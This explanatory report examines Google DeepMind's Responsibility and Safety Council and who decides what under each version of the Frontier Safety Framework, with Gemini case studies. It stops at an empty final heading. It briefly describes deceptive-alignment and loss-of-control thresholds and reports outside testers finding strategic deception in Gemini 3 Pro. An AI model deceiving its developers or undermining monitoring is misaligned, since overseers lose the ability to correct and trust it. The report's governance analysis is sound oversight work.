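# The Responsibility and Safety Council's role under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

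## What is the Responsibility and Safety Council, and what decisions does the framework create?

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of protocols for detecting and managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. These include major cyberattacks, help with biological or nuclear weapons, and large-scale manipulation of people. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, issued version 1.0 on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Google has separate policies for less extreme matters such as privacy and offensive content.

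The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) is an internal review group at Google DeepMind. It is older than the Frontier Safety Framework and has a much wider remit. The company linked the two in version 2.0 of the framework, which listed the RSC as one of three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous capability. How much power that gave the council depends on what it ordinarily does and on which steps of the framework require a decision.

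### What the council does

Google DeepMind's web page *Responsibility & Safety* describes the RSC as a "longstanding internal review group" that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, "advising and partnering with research and product teams" on the highest-impact work. The page does not mention a power to stop a project.

Google's AI Principles date from 2018. In 2023 they consisted of seven objectives, such as social benefit and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Google revised them in 2025. Its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) puts at their core the pursuit of AI whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". A review on those terms weighs good against harm in general. The framework is narrower and covers whether a model has reached a particular dangerous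 level of ability and what the company should do if it has.

The fullest public account of how the council works is a three-year-old letter, Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which answers questions from the British government. A specialist group, the Responsible Development and Innovation team, works with a model's developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document on the model's risks, benefits and planned safeguards. The RSC considers this assessment together with test results, then recommends whether development or deployment should go ahead, and may recommend conditions. The company also said the council had sometimes prompted new safeguards, such as SynthID, a tool that puts hidden watermarks in AI-generated material.

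The release of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, shows what such a review can look like. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts while developing the model and produced an ethics and safety assessment before releasing it. According to Google, a "council of senior internal experts in AI responsibility and safety" then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback. The procedure matches the RSC's, but Google did not name the council or report whether the feedback changed anything.

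Google (2025) described the RSC more recently in an April 2025 report to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how it follows the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI. During development, the RSC reviews the first ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities and gives guidance. Later it looks at data on the model's performance, and "RSC decisions inform releases". "Decisions" is a stronger word than the "recommendations" of 2023, but a decision that informs a release still leaves somebody else to approve it. Google submitted the report two months after version 2.0 of the framework, and the report's description of the council did not include approving response plans.

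### Who sits on it

The 2023 letter describes the members as a rotating set of senior leaders from different teams and functions. It says the council had met regularly for "more than five years", so the meetings began in 2018 at the latest. Google's website names Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs. None of these descriptions lists the other members or gives a quorum, a voting rule, minutes, or a count of projects the council stopped or changed. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a research team may overrule the council's advice, or who would settle the disagreement.

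Google DeepMind's page still gave Ibrahim's old title in a September 2026 copy, although Fortune (2026) had reported in August that Ibrahim became chief AI readiness officer earlier in the year. According to Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, a recruitment-site profile and a weak source, the new job includes leading the Responsibility team. That would make it plausible that Ibrahim still has a role on the council, but no public source confirms it. King was still vice president for responsibility in February 2026, when Richardson and King (2026) introduced Google's annual report on responsible AI in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*. Ibrahim and King are best regarded as the last co-chairs Google has publicly named.

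In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over the running of Google DeepMind and that Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, would become its chair. Neither of their messages mentions the RSC. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave Google DeepMind in early September for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some members feared losing access to the people who develop Gemini. Google replied that bringing its responsibility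 teams closer together would strengthen their ability to inform safety. The move could matter to the RSC, which depends on assessments that other people prepare, but neither outlet reported what would happen to the RSC.

### The bodies beside it

Several other groups at Google have a part in decisions of this kind, and some of their names are easy to confuse.

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, works closely with the RSC on extreme risks from future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The Trust & Compliance Council is a Google body outside Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of the framework lists both councils, along with the RSC, as possible approvers of response plans. Little else is public about the Trust & Compliance Council, which does not appear in the governance passages of Google's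 2025 and 2026 progress reports or of the OECD submission.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes two more bodies. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new models and "approves model releases". The AGI Futures Council consists of members of Google's senior management and of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, and has no stated role in individual releases.

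The 2026 report does not mention the RSC in that passage on governance forums or anywhere else. In the 2025 report, Google attributed launch decisions to "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" without saying which body they sat on. In the OECD submission, Google described the RSC's part in releases but did not mention the forum. Google does not explain in any of the three documents how the council and the forum relate. The council may advise the forum, which would fit the statement that the council's decisions "inform" releases. It is also possible that the forum has taken over work the council used to do, or that the same executives sit on both. The council's absence from the 2026 report is weak evidence that Google abolished it, since the company still described it as active on its website that September. The absence does suggest that by early 2026 Google regarded the forum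 as the body that gives models final approval.

### One model's path through the framework

Google DeepMind outlined a procedure for dangerous capabilities in the 2023 letter, seven months before version 1.0. Staff would put each model in a risk category before training and watch during training for performance above their predictions. Developers who wanted to relax the safeguards afterwards would have to go to an "expert committee". Google DeepMind did not identify this committee as the RSC or any other existing body.

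The framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to reduce it. In the OECD submission, Google described misuse CCLs, which concern what people could do with a model, and deceptive alignment CCLs, which concern a model that might work against its developers while appearing to follow them. Google added a CCL for harmful manipulation later in 2025. Version 3.1 also has Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm.

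In this example, the model, Heron, and all the numbers are invented. The CCL for cyberattacks is a written description, perhaps that the model could give attackers substantial help with very damaging operations. Google DeepMind tests how close Heron is to this threshold with an early warning evaluation, here a set of 40 hacking exercises. The testers give Heron scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, because outsiders will probably build such software once they have access to the model.

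Suppose the staff estimate that a model able to solve 30 of the exercises has probably reached the CCL. They set a lower score as an alert threshold, to flag models that may reach the CCL before the next assessment. If models gain about two exercises a month and are tested every three months, a threshold of 20 is safe enough, because a model that scores 19 should score about 25 on the next test. If progress doubles to four exercises a month, the same model would score 31 and would have passed the CCL before any alert. The company would then have to lower the threshold or test more often. Google told the OECD that it may do either when its safety buffer looks too small.

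The first decision comes before Heron has a score, when someone must choose the exercises, the interval between tests and the alert threshold. These seemingly technical choices determine which models come before a senior review body. Heron solves 24 exercises, which triggers an alert with a threshold of 20 but would not have with a threshold of 26.

Next, somebody must decide how to interpret the score of 24. The exercises may have leaked into Heron's training data, which would inflate the score. They may also leave out the hardest parts of a real attack. Google DeepMind can run further tests, or bring in outside evaluators with the relevant expertise, before deciding whether Heron is as close to the CCL as the score suggests.

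Once the company concludes that a model has reached an alert threshold, it draws up a response plan. Heron's plan might restrict access to its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could remove its safeguards. It might also include training Heron to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, and checking for accounts that seem to be preparing an attack. For a deceptive alignment CCL, the plan might rely instead on automated monitoring of what the model does. Somebody must judge whether these measures are enough and approve the plan, and version 2.0 named the RSC as a possible approver.

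An alert is only a warning, so someone must still judge whether Heron has reached the CCL. More thorough tests help, but no score is enough to decide this, because the CCL describes harm in the world and the tests only approximate it. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about the same results.

If Heron has reached the CCL, its developers prepare a safety case, an argument others can assess that the risks tied to the CCL have been reduced to an acceptable level. They might report that specialists spent weeks trying to get past Heron's safeguards and obtained little of use, and that the monitoring team caught most of the attempts. Somebody must then decide whether the evidence supports the claim and how much remaining risk is acceptable. Better testing cannot answer the second question, which is not technical. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the framework leave the decision to an unnamed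 "appropriate governance function".

The last step is the deployment decision. A sound safety case covering cyberattacks is not enough to justify releasing Heron, since the model may still fail a review for privacy or child safety. Somebody has to bring these findings together and approve the launch, refuse it, or limit it, for instance to a small group of trusted testers. In its 2026 account, Google said the Launch Review forum gives that approval, but did not say whether the forum also judges the safety case or receives a verdict on it from the RSC or another body.

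## Who decides what in each version of the framework?

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, was seven pages long and had no section on governance. Version 2.0 (2025) added a short one, including two sentences that contain the framework's only mention of the RSC. Version 3.0 (2025), published that September, omitted both sentences. Version 3.1 (2026) is 20 pages long and has a governance section again, but the section names nobody.

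The table compares the versions on four decisions. Words in quotation marks are Google DeepMind's own.

| Decision | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears of an alert | No one named; company "exploring" a policy | No one named | No one named | No one named |
| Who approves the response plan | No approver | Bodies "such as" the AGI Safety Council, the RSC "and/or" the Trust & Compliance Council | No approver | No approver |
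| Who permits deployment of a model at a CCL | No one named | "Appropriate corporate governance body", for general availability only | "Appropriate governance function", for all external and some internal deployments | Same wording; the function also decides at TCLs |
| Who reviews the framework and adherence to it | No one named | AGI Safety Council, for implementation | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", yearly | Same wording, yearly |

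### Who hears about an alert

Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, algorithms and computing power. The company had not settled who would hear the results. In a list of future work, it wrote that it was "exploring internal policies around alerting relevant stakeholder bodies" when a model met the thresholds. In some cases the alerts would also cover the plans for reducing the risk and how well those plans had worked.

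"Stakeholder bodies" probably means governments or outside specialists rather than internal councils such as the RSC, because the phrase appears under the heading "Involving external authorities and experts" and the next sentence is about independent third parties. Even if the phrase includes the RSC, the company was only considering a policy, so version 1.0 gave the council no right to receive alerts. The council may still have learned of some test results through its ordinary reviews.

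Version 2.0 did not require the company to notify anyone internally either. It did require approval of the response plan, so whichever body the company chose to approve it would almost certainly have learned of the alert that prompted the plan. Version 3.0 removed the approval requirement, and with it this indirect way of learning about alerts. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the company assesses how close the model is to the CCL, "involving internal and external experts as needed".

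Since version 2.0, the company has also said that it aims to inform government authorities if a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This comes much later than an alert. None of the versions identifies who would decide whether a model meets these conditions.

### Who approves the response plan

The procedure in version 1.0 consists only of the statement "we will formulate a response plan", where "we" is the company, and a list of things to consider, such as the test results and the setting in which people would use the model. The document does not separate writing a plan from approving it, so the staff who wrote a plan could have been the only people to judge it.

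Google DeepMind introduced that separation in version 2.0. For Google models that reached an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies", with the three councils given as examples, would review and approve the response plan. No other version gives the RSC as much power. A body that approves plans can presumably also refuse them, which goes beyond the council's usual advisory work.

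In version 2.0, the company promised that plans would be approved but did not specify who would approve them. "Such as" introduces examples, so the company could have used a body that was not on the list. "And/or" allows any one or more of the three councils, so plans could have been approved without the RSC. "Appropriate" means that somebody had to choose the right body for each case, but version 2.0 does not specify who would choose or by what rule. The AGI Safety Council might have taken plans about deceptive alignment and the RSC plans about misuse, which would suit what each council does, but this is a guess.

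Suppose that Heron, the invented model from the previous section, had set off its cyberattack alert in the spring of 2025. Google DeepMind would have complied with the framework even if the Trust & Compliance Council alone had approved Heron's plan and the RSC had never seen it. If the RSC had rejected the plan and the AGI Safety Council had then approved it, the framework would have had no rule for settling the conflict.

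Some evidence suggests that the clause described arrangements that were in use. In announcing version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had already implemented the framework in its safety and governance processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. Helen King, co-chair of the RSC, helped lead work on versions 1.0 and 2.0. Lila Ibrahim, the other co-chair, and Shane Legg, who heads the AGI Safety Council, contributed to version 2.0. This evidence does not show which council handled which plan.

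In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the councils' names. It kept the requirement that someone approve safety cases but dropped the one for response plans. This returned response plans to roughly their 2024 arrangement, with the company formulating and applying them and no stated approver.

The company has not publicly explained the change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced version 3.0 and described its new material on manipulation, misalignment and risk assessment, but did not mention the councils. Since King co-wrote it, the company is unlikely to have cut the RSC out without the council's leaders knowing. Google may have wanted to avoid revising a public document every time it reorganised its committees, which would explain the missing names but not the missing approval step.

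Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph governance section in version 3.1. It states that responsibilities for assessing and reducing risks are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and that the arrangements include legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The document does not include the definitions or the allocation. A reviewer at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, called the section "thin" in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

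Version 3.1 also added "updating the alert threshold" to what a response plan may include, provided the company judges that a model's risks are acceptable and its abilities still distant from the CCL. Heron scored 24 against a threshold of 20, and under this provision the staff could respond by raising the threshold to 26. That might be sensible if the exercises had turned out to be easier than expected. But the staff would be changing the threshold after a model had crossed it, and the framework does not require a second opinion at that point, when one would be useful.

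### Who permits deployment

Version 1.0 sorted deployment safeguards into four levels. At the third, Google DeepMind could deploy a model only after its safeguards had met a robustness target, which the company would derive from a safety case. The company did not say who would decide whether a model had met this condition, and it described the safeguard options as illustrative.

Under version 2.0, a model that had reached a misuse CCL could go to general availability only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" found the safety case for that CCL adequate. This probably referred to the three councils, because Google DeepMind used almost the same phrase to introduce them elsewhere in the document. But it did not name them here, so version 2.0 never expressly gave the RSC a say over deployment. For deceptive alignment, the company said only that it expected to follow a similar process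 in future.

This rule applied only to general availability releases, which Google DeepMind defined in a footnote as "public deployments intended for production use" without significant restrictions on who may use the model or for what. A release to selected customers was not covered, because it restricted who could use the model. A public preview might not be covered either, however many people used it, if the company considered it experimental and not yet meant for production.

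In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended the review to all external deployments of a model that had reached a CCL. For the CCLs on machine learning research and development, which cover models that could speed up or automate AI research, it also added large-scale internal deployments. Flynn and colleagues explained that internal use can also pose risks at these levels.

Version 3.0 also set a test for safety cases, which version 2.0 had required to be "adequate" without defining the term. Safeguards now pass if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 also required the company to send material updates to a safety case back to the governance function after release. Version 2.0 had provided for such updates but had not required anyone to review them.

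Version 3.0 made approval easier in one respect by letting the company consider other companies' models when it judges a misuse risk. If a rival's public model has reached the same CCL and has weaker safeguards, a Google release is less likely to add much to the danger. This is a reasonable way to measure what one more release changes, but every developer can make the same calculation, and the least careful developer then sets the standard for the rest.

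The framework also changed its term for the decision-maker from "corporate governance body" to "governance function". A body is normally a group of people who meet, while a function could be a committee, a department or one executive. Version 3.1 keeps the newer term but does not define it in its new glossary. The function could be the Launch Review forum, but the framework does not mention that forum.

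Under version 3.1, this function must also decide whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, is acceptable. For a model at a CCL, a safety case supplements the assessment of that risk. A model that has reached only a TCL also needs the function's acceptance. One of the two TCLs covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that they might undermine human control. Version 3.0 treated this danger as exploratory and had no criteria for accepting the risk, so version 3.1 is the first to assign an approver for it.

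The rule for internal use also changed, from "large scale" deployments to "high-risk" ones. Google DeepMind defines high-risk deployments as releases to employees for uses that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. A dozen researchers who have a model run experiments autonomously could now need approval, while a writing assistant for the whole workforce might not. The new test reflects risk better than the number of users does, but the framework does not specify who classifies each use.

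Other parts of version 3.1 narrow when the company must test a model. Version 3.0 called for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, without exceptions. A footnote in version 3.1 allows the company to skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, for example to a few trusted testers. The governance function must first decide that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL, and a CCL would also require a safety case. This is defensible for a small private trial, provided that the function assumes the model has reached those levels when it judges the risk.

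Version 3.1 also raised the threshold for reassessing an updated model. Under version 3.0, meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to require a further risk assessment. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the change could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The staff who make that judgement decide whether the governance function has a new assessment to consider.

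### Who can halt work

A review body has most power when it can stop a project, and the framework's wording on this point has changed with every version. Under version 1.0, if a model reached its thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The second option meant that this was not an unconditional promise to stop. The purpose was still clear, because models were not to reach CCLs without appropriate security, and models that had reached them were not to be deployed without appropriate safeguards.

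Under version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or further development until the company can apply adequate safeguards. This version replaced "would" with "may" and dropped the statement of purpose, but it added a requirement that a governance body approve the plan. If Google DeepMind had sent a plan to the RSC, the council could have withheld approval until the plan included a pause. This is the closest any version comes to giving the RSC the power to halt work, and it depended on the company choosing the RSC to approve the plan. Version 2.0 also does not specify whether work on the model had to stop while a plan awaited approval.

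Versions 3.0 and 3.1 set conditions under which the company will treat a model's risk as acceptable. They do not mention a hold, so the reader must infer that work stops if a model fails to meet these conditions. A model that has reached no threshold passes automatically. One that has reached a misuse CCL passes if its deployment safeguards have reduced the risk enough and its weights are adequately secured.

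The conditions are much weaker for development than for deployment. The first condition applies only to deployment, so continued development depends only on security. The company can meet the security condition by applying the recommended security level, by judging that its security is adequate because it matches the protection given to other models of similar ability, or by deciding that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 explicitly mentioned a pause in development. Under the current version, a pause would follow only if the company judged its own security inadequate on all of these grounds.

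The latest revision made this passage stricter in one place and weaker in another. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind said that it would accept the risk "if, for example", the conditions held, which left room to accept it for other reasons. Version 3.1 omits "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. But it also omits "reliably" from the earlier statement of confidence that the process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. Both versions warn that these assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", so it matters a good deal who makes them.

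### Who reviews the framework itself

Google DeepMind planned to have version 1.0 in operation by early 2025 and to review it periodically, but did not say who would do so. Version 2.0, the version that named the RSC, assigned periodic reviews of the framework's implementation to the AGI Safety Council and gave the RSC no stated part in them. The review clause is the only one in any version that assigns a task to a single named body without "such as" or "and/or".

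In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed this caveat in version 3.0, so on paper its commitment no longer depends on what competitors do. It kept only the observation that the measures would protect society effectively if other developers took them too.

Version 3.0 also made the review rules stricter by requiring an update at least once a year, and sooner if the company had reasonable grounds to think that the framework, or its adherence to it, had materially weakened. For each update, Google DeepMind would assess whether the framework was still suitable and whether the company had followed it, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review the results. This duty is firmer than the AGI Safety Council's periodic review, but version 3.0 no longer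 named who was responsible, and the company did not commit to publishing the assessment. Version 3.1 changed the yearly update to a yearly review, which may leave the document unchanged.

No later version appears to have replaced 3.1. It was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed CCLs and TCLs separately, as expected under version 3.1. The next yearly review of the framework, and of the company's adherence to it, is due by April 2027.

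## What happened when Gemini models reached alert thresholds?

Google has reported that at least four models reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deep Think also reached one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In that instance, Google said the RSC reviewed the safety case, which is the clearest public evidence of the council acting under the framework.

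The table covers the three releases from 2025.

| Model | Version in force | Google's finding | What the framework required | Who reviewed it, according to Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | Cyber alert; no CCL reached | A response plan approved by a governance body | RSC received general safety results; no approver named for the plan |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 2.0 | Cyber and CBRN alerts; CBRN CCL not ruled out at launch | An approved response plan; a safety case only if the model had reached the CCL | RSC reviewed a safety case |
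| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | Cyber alert; no CCL reached | A response plan, with no approver | "Google's internal decision making processes" |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, less than two months after publishing version 2.0 of the framework, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses, limits and safety results. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed its "assurance evaluations" before the release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later.

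In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, published on 16 April 2025, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, it dropped the promise of separate reports from the introduction. A spokesperson had meanwhile told Fortune that fuller safety reports would come "once per model family".

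Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, almost three months after the launch. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. At that CCL, a model could help people carry out high-impact attacks at a tenth of the usual cost or less. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. The model solved 6 of the 12 hard exercises in a set on skills that attackers need, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. In a separate set on autonomous attacks, it solved 1 of the 13 hard exercises. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL but that models might do so "in the foreseeable future".

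Under version 2.0, this alert called for a response plan approved by a governance body. Google wrote that it was "putting in place a response plan", which included testing cyber abilities more often and speeding up work on safeguards. It did not say whether the plan had been approved yet, or by whom. By then, the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for about twelve weeks. This does not prove a breach, because Google tested several versions of the model up to June and the alert may have come after the March launch.

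The RSC appears in the technical report in connection with other tests, called assurance evaluations. Staff outside the model's development team run these tests and keep the questions from the developers. For Gemini 2.5, the tests covered child safety, other harmful content and unfair bias. Google reported the results to the RSC "as part of model release review". It described the framework's tests separately and did not say who received those results. The RSC would probably have heard about a cyber alert while reviewing the release, but its documented role here was an ordinary review of the model's general safety.

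The late documentation is weak evidence that Google skipped its internal review. The spokesperson's statement in April and the technical report in June both describe assurance evaluations that informed release decisions. But outsiders had no way to check the results that spring, while people were already using the model.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once before answering. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) is much more detailed than most model cards. Google ran the full set of framework tests because Deep Think differed so much from earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

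The difficult result concerned CBRN Uplift Level 1. Version 2.0 defined this CCL as giving a "low-resourced actor" significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses, enough to substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Google had eight internal and seven external experts work through attack scenarios with the model, then estimate how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They thought it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts of an attack.

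Other evidence was more reassuring. The model did not consistently get users past all the most difficult steps, and outside testers' interim results included mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that, without further study, it could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL. It released the model with additional safeguards while that study continued.

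Version 2.0 did not clearly cover this situation, because its safety case rule applied to models that had reached a misuse CCL and Google did not know whether Deep Think had. Under the most lenient reading, Google could have argued that no safety case was required, but it prepared one anyway. It wrote that, in line with the framework, the safety case was "developed and reviewed by Google DeepMind’s Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) before launch".

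This is the best evidence that the council did the work version 2.0 seemed to assign it. The sentence concerns one model and one kind of risk, and it places the review before the launch. Elsewhere in the card, Google calls the council its "internal governance body" and says it reviewed assurance results and "made release decisions". That goes further than Google's statement to the OECD in April 2025 that the council's decisions "inform releases". But the passage appears in a general list of safety practices, so it is weaker evidence than the sentence on the safety case.

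The card's wording leaves some doubt about how independent the review was. Read literally, it means that the council both developed and reviewed the safety case, and so checked its own work. More probably, specialists wrote the safety case and the council reviewed it, as happens with ethics and safety assessments. Google also wrote only that the safety case was "reviewed", whereas version 2.0 required a governance body to find it adequate. The launch implies that somebody did, but the card does not record a vote, conditions or objections.

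Google did not publish the safety case, but it outlined the safeguards behind it. Specialists identified the steps at which an attacker with few resources would most likely get stuck. Google then trained the model to withhold help with those steps, added filters for the same purpose, and limited how many requests each user could make. Automated systems and then human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, check how people use the model, and Google can disable the accounts of those who seriously misuse it. Building a CBRN weapon takes a long time and would require many exchanges with the model, so Google would have repeated chances to notice an attacker. This argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how often the filters and reviewers miss something, and the model card contains no figures on that.

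Google reported that its protection of the model's weights already met the level the framework recommended for this CCL, so the uncertainty about Deep Think's abilities left no known gap in security.

Three months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It did not describe the analysis or say whether the RSC had considered it. Google had rewritten this CCL in September. The new definition concerns help to people with low to medium resources that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google does not specify which definition it used for the later finding. If it used the new one, the finding does not fully answer the question left open in August.

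### Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when version 3.0 was in force. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber exercises, against 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the records of those attempts, concluded that the model could probably have solved both exercises properly, and counted them. The result put the model above the alert threshold.

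Google had expected this test to become too easy for models and had worked with an outside company on a harder one. The older exercises each test a single difficult task, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The 13 new ones simulate complete attacks, in which the model has to find a way in, explore the network and break into further machines. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any of them from start to finish. Based on these preliminary results, Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL.

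When announcing version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said it reviews safety cases before external launches "when relevant CCLs are reached". Gemini 3 Pro had reached only an alert threshold, so no such review was due, and Google deemed it "acceptable for deployment". Google continued to apply cyber safeguards as a precaution, but the framework did not require the governance function to judge whether they were adequate.

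The finding that the model was below the CCL therefore mattered a great deal, and the cyber results left room for disagreement. The CCL concerns how much a model helps human attackers, and a model that fails to complete an attack alone might still carry out most of the steps for a person who can manage the rest. Google similarly noted in the Deep Think card that even partial automation of these skills could reduce the resources an attacker needs. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 exercises, which suggests that it could help considerably with separate parts of an attack, but its 13 failures show that it could not yet join them together. Google's cybersecurity experts weighed these results and decided that the model had not reached the CCL.

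The CBRN result also depended on Google's choice of method. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in August. Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology tests and about the same on a set of virology tests. Google attributed this to a revised method that was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". There were good reasons for the revision. Answering biology questions is very different from producing a weapon, and Google considered early results from a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI help. However, Google revised the method soon after a model had reached the threshold under the old one, and it does not say who approved the change.

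Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's specialists judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed or understanding its own situation. Their opinion was sufficient, without anyone's approval, because version 3.0 of the framework had no criteria for accepting this kind of risk.

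Google wrote only that the decision to launch the model was "reviewed and approved through Google’s internal decision making processes", without naming who approved it. The report names one committee, the Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, which is chaired by academics from outside the company. That committee approved a study, with 610 participants, of whether the model could manipulate people.

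Google reports that a review took place but does not disclose which body conducted it. The RSC may have done so, as it had for Deep Think three months earlier, but the Launch Review forum, which approves releases, is at least as likely. The November wording may be vaguer because Google had removed the councils' names from the framework in September.

Published reports also give a one-sided picture of the RSC's decisions, because Google writes model cards for models it releases. If the RSC had blocked a model, or delayed one until its developers improved the safeguards, there might be no card recording that decision. A run of approvals in these documents is what one would expect from either a weak council or a strict one whose refusals stay private.

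### Releases in 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro (whose number is unrelated to version 3.1 of the framework) again reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of companies' policy documents, adds that Google kept its safeguards in place. As of July 2026, Google DeepMind's page about the framework still had only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

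Cyber alerts have become routine for Google's leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successors have set them off, but Google has not found that any of these models reached the cyber CCL. This may only mean that the safety margin is wide, as intended. But once every new model sets off the alert, the alert no longer helps identify which ones need a closer look, and more depends on the experts who decide whether a model has reached the CCL.

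Gemini 4 Argon was the first model of the next generation. Google gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the same day that a wider release would follow soon. Google published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October.

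The partners therefore had the model about two weeks before the public had that account. This is compatible with version 3.1, which requires an assessment before the first external deployment but does not require publication by then. Google might even have used the exemption that lets low-risk trials go ahead without capability tests. It is debatable whether a release to cybersecurity specialists counts as low-risk, since they are well placed to find a model's most dangerous abilities, but also to use them for defence.

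In its October safety report on Argon, Google assessed the model against CCLs and against lower thresholds, called TCLs, for CBRN risks and loss of control. The TCLs give the governance function a larger role than it had for Gemini 3 Pro. There are no TCLs for cyberattacks, the area in which Gemini models have most often set off alerts.

Google also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of that research with people still involved. This suggests that the company did not think Argon had reached the CCL for speeding up AI research.

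On 28 October, less than a month after Argon, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's "next frontier model" and advertised its cybersecurity abilities. Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it from 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). If Carbon counts as a new frontier model under version 3.1, as Google's description implies, it needed a risk assessment separate from Argon's.

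## Can internal bodies hold Google to the framework?

Google employees run the framework's tests, interpret the results and decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can rarely challenge a particular decision because Google publishes so little about how it was made. Their criticism has mostly been about whether anyone at Google has the authority to refuse a launch and whether the company's commitments are specific enough that it could be held to them.

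### Who could refuse a launch?

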